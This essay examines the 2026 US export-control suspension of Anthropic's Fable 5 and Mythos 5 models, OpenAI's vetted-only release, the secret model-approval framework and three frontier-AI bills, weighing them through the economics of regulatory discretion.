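In June 2026, American officials began deciding which AI models could go on sale, although Congress had passed no law giving them that power. Until then, economists who feared such power had to use drug approval and trucking licences as their examples. The administration had promised to leave AI companies alone, so a general enthusiasm for regulation does not explain its actions.

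### An order that disclaimed licensing

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to the signing of an executive order on AI planned for late May, but abruptly postponed it. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer released it more widely. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. On 2 June, President Trump signed a nearly identical order with a limit of 30 days, which gave them most of the reduction they wanted.

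The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. Because the tests measure only hacking ability, they would miss a model whose main danger is that it could help someone design a pathogen.

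One clause rules out treating any of this as authority for compulsory licensing. A later clause preserves whatever legal powers government departments already have.

Early readers disagreed about what this meant. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* took the first clause to rule out an "FDA for AI", but added that a compulsory system would need exactly this kind of government test for dangerous models. Dean Ball argued that the supposedly voluntary programme was a licensing scheme. Within ten days, the clause about existing powers proved to be the important one.

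### How an export rule became a ban

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend their software. Fable 5 went on general release with filters that block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the filters. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, rang the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to tell him about it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

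The next afternoon the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

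Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the letter's most likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for something that might help to develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to companies selling semiconductors to China, but never one this broad. Congress also exempted most decisions under the act from the usual public comment and court review, which makes it easier for officials to act quickly and without explanation.

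On 26 June the department allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls four days later, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

### Two accounts of one Friday

The White House called the export controls a last resort, and officials blamed Anthropic's conduct for them. One official told Fox Business that the company had shown "recklessness" and had not taken the request to fix the fault seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Several people said the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the June order. ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026)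 reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said publicly that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak.

Officials told Axios that they had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A person close to Anthropic said the company had cut off that access without any threat of controls.

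Anthropic gives an almost opposite account of that Friday, saying the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. According to a person close to the company, officials first asked it to take the model down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the fault. The same person denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter did not explain the national security concern, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

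Accounts of the telephone calls also conflict, and nobody outside the calls can tell which is right. An official said Anthropic had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. The person close to the company said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Officials said the jailbreak gave users the full hacking abilities of Mythos. This would have been serious, since Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. But Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that three less capable models, including a Chinese one, found the same flaws that Fable found. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do this too, including its small Haiku 4.5.

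If those tests are right, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable was withdrawn. The published evidence supports Anthropic on this point, although much of it comes from the company. Anthropic named the models it tested, which makes its claim easy to check. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports that more than 100 experts signed an open letter against the controls, arguing that the government had taken the best tools away from people who defend software. Officials may have had secret evidence, but they have not published any.

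The intervention did lead to one change in the model. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers.

### OpenAI's turn

Some people suspected that the government was taking revenge on Anthropic. The company had been arguing with the Department of War over military uses of its models, and in February the department had designated it a supply chain risk. One commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that officials were really so frightened of the model, and thought they were using the law to hurt a company they disliked.

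On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. According to Stratfor, OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default but was the best way to get wider access later. A year earlier Altman had called compulsory approval disastrous.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as an answer to whether the government had singled out Anthropic. Those limits make a grudge against Anthropic a poor explanation for the whole policy. But officials made their request to OpenAI before its models were widely available and acted against Anthropic three days after a public launch, so they may still have treated Anthropic more harshly because of the earlier quarrel.

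The order had given officials until about 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They reportedly finished it early that month but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to enforce a request for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, also described the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. It was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release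 information about the framework.

### Reading the episode as proof of government failure

Tyler Cowen warned in his Free Press article "A dangerous turn in AI" that this kind of intervention could cripple AI progress around the world. He thought the danger of a partly jailbroken Fable was debatable. Ball complained on Hyperdimensional in late June that literally nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. The administration did not seem to know which safety practices would satisfy it. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the question, but four months later Lawfare was still asking which models the system covered.

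Officials' own explanations support him. They said Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June order, but the order was voluntary, and its framework did not exist on 12 June. A person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the solution might come down to an "attitude fix", after which everyone would feel "safe, secure and happy", but a developer cannot test a model for that before launch.

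Secrecy also makes safety rules less effective. Suppose officials will approve a model only if it has one particular safeguard out of five, each of which costs 20 million dollars, and will not say which one. The developer can spend 100 million on all five, or spend 20 million on one and face an 80 per cent chance of guessing wrong. If the officials published the requirement, the developer would spend 20 million and the model would have the right safeguard on launch day. Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train a model to pass them, but this does not justify hiding the standard, the deadline or the way to appeal. Examiners publish all three while keeping their questions secret.

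The episode is therefore good evidence for the part of the government-failure prior that concerns discretion, but weaker evidence for some of its more specific predictions. Stigler expected industries to use licensing to keep out newcomers, but the two companies that officials restricted were leading developers. Amazon did start the affair, and CEPA points out that it both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. It therefore had reasons to want Fable to succeed and reasons to want it delayed, though neither interest makes its report false.

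An unwritten standard could still become a barrier to entry. Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington and says it worked closely with the government for more than two weeks. It also promised officials wider early access to its models, dedicated staff and a large amount of computing power. A startup with ten employees could do little of this. Some of Anthropic's promises continued work it was already doing, so it is hard to tell how much the government obtained because Fable was off the market. But a company whose model is off the market has good reason to agree to more than the law requires.

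Cochrane predicted that officials with power over a model's release would first ask it who won the 2020 election. In public, officials complained only about hacking and foreign access, but while the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot check whether it also covers models' answers about politics.

The evidence for the comparison with drug approval is also mixed. Lutnick, Bessent and their colleagues had the same motive to be cautious as a drug regulator, but they reversed themselves in less than three weeks. Hundreds of millions of people had noticed that Fable was missing. If the government had stopped Fable before launch, it might have felt much less pressure to relent.

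One episode should not change anyone's mind very much. Suppose an economist thinks it equally likely that officials with this power use it arbitrarily nine times in ten or four times in ten. After seeing one arbitrary use, she should be 69 per cent confident in the higher rate, up from 50. The restrictions on OpenAI barely count as a second observation, because the same administration imposed them in the same month over the same kind of danger. She also can't learn from this episode how often a different government would behave this way, how officials would handle evidence about pathogens, or whether anyone would have misused Fable if it had stayed available.

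### Reading it as the result of having no law

The same facts support a quite different conclusion, because developers in 2026 were not free to release what they liked. Economists who oppose a licensing law usually compare it with a market in which developers have that freedom. Congress had passed no such law and the president had expressly disclaimed licensing, but the government had still stopped two models within ten days, using an act written for goods such as semiconductors. In May 2025 the same Commerce Department had announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's export rule for AI because the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

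Demsetz wanted analysts to compare arrangements that are really available, so by his standard an economist should compare a licensing law with the power officials already have. Axios called the way officials used that power a "shadow AI policy", in which the government shapes the industry case by case without ever spelling out the rules. Just Security argues that unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may only be able to issue more private, one-off orders. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry began to miss Biden-style regulation. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

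A statute can restrain officials. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Someone who mainly fears arbitrary officials could see that as the bill's chief merit. It is also a reason to look closely at Anthropic's interest in the bill, since the company had just lost its best product for 19 days.

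The second reading has two weaknesses. First, a licensing law would not repeal the Export Control Reform Act, so unless Congress also narrowed that act, the commerce secretary could send a developer another private letter even after a regulator had approved its model. Second, a consistent sceptic might ask Congress to limit the government's existing power without creating a new one. That would be the most libertarian response to the episode, though Ball would doubt that such a limit could last once national security agencies saw AI models as weapons.

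Clear rules may also delay more models than arbitrary intervention does. Suppose officials with no licensing law hold up one release in ten for 20 days, an average delay of two days per release. A statute that made every developer wait 30 days would make the average delay 15 times as long. Developers might still prefer the statute, because they could plan for the wait and would not have to withdraw a product that customers already relied on. But a law that restrains officials does not necessarily leave companies freer, and an economist who cares mostly about the cost of delay could reasonably prefer the arbitrary interventions of 2026.

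### How much discretion Congress might grant

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who runs the tests and what developers must do before releasing a model.

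| Bill | Who tests the models | What the developer must do | Where officials have most discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Deciding which models are dangerous enough to block |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Granting or refusing approval |
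| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet safety standards that the government sets | Setting the standards, blocking models and limiting how fast abilities grow |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act places the fewest demands on companies of the three, so public choice economists might like it best. Its original version, which she introduced with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. Without a binding standard, however, a power to block dangerous models leaves officials to decide what "dangerous" means, much as they did in June. How much discretion they have depends on how tightly the bill defines the word and whether a developer can appeal.

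Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the plainest example of prior approval. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. That would be an improvement if officials had to publish their criteria and give reasons for refusing a model. The bill would also make officials' control over market entry permanent. Approving models automatically when officials miss a deadline would help, because officials would then have to justify a delay instead of letting one happen. Using independent testers leaves less to officials' judgement but, as in Ball's scheme, raises the question of who chooses and pays the testers.

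The SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and one Republican, would give officials the most power. It would let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Officials could also examine models that a company uses only internally, where the most dangerous ones may appear first. An economist who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent might accept that much discretion, but one who puts it at 0.1 per cent probably would not. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, and courts would decide those cases without any official having to approve a release.

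All three bills would give this power to the department that sent the letter to Anthropic, and the president can fire its secretary at will. The SAFE AI Act's timetable makes this more worrying, because the secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would start almost immediately, while most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If the safety standards are among the delayed measures, the secretary could stop models during those months without a published standard to judge them by, as Lutnick did on 12 June.
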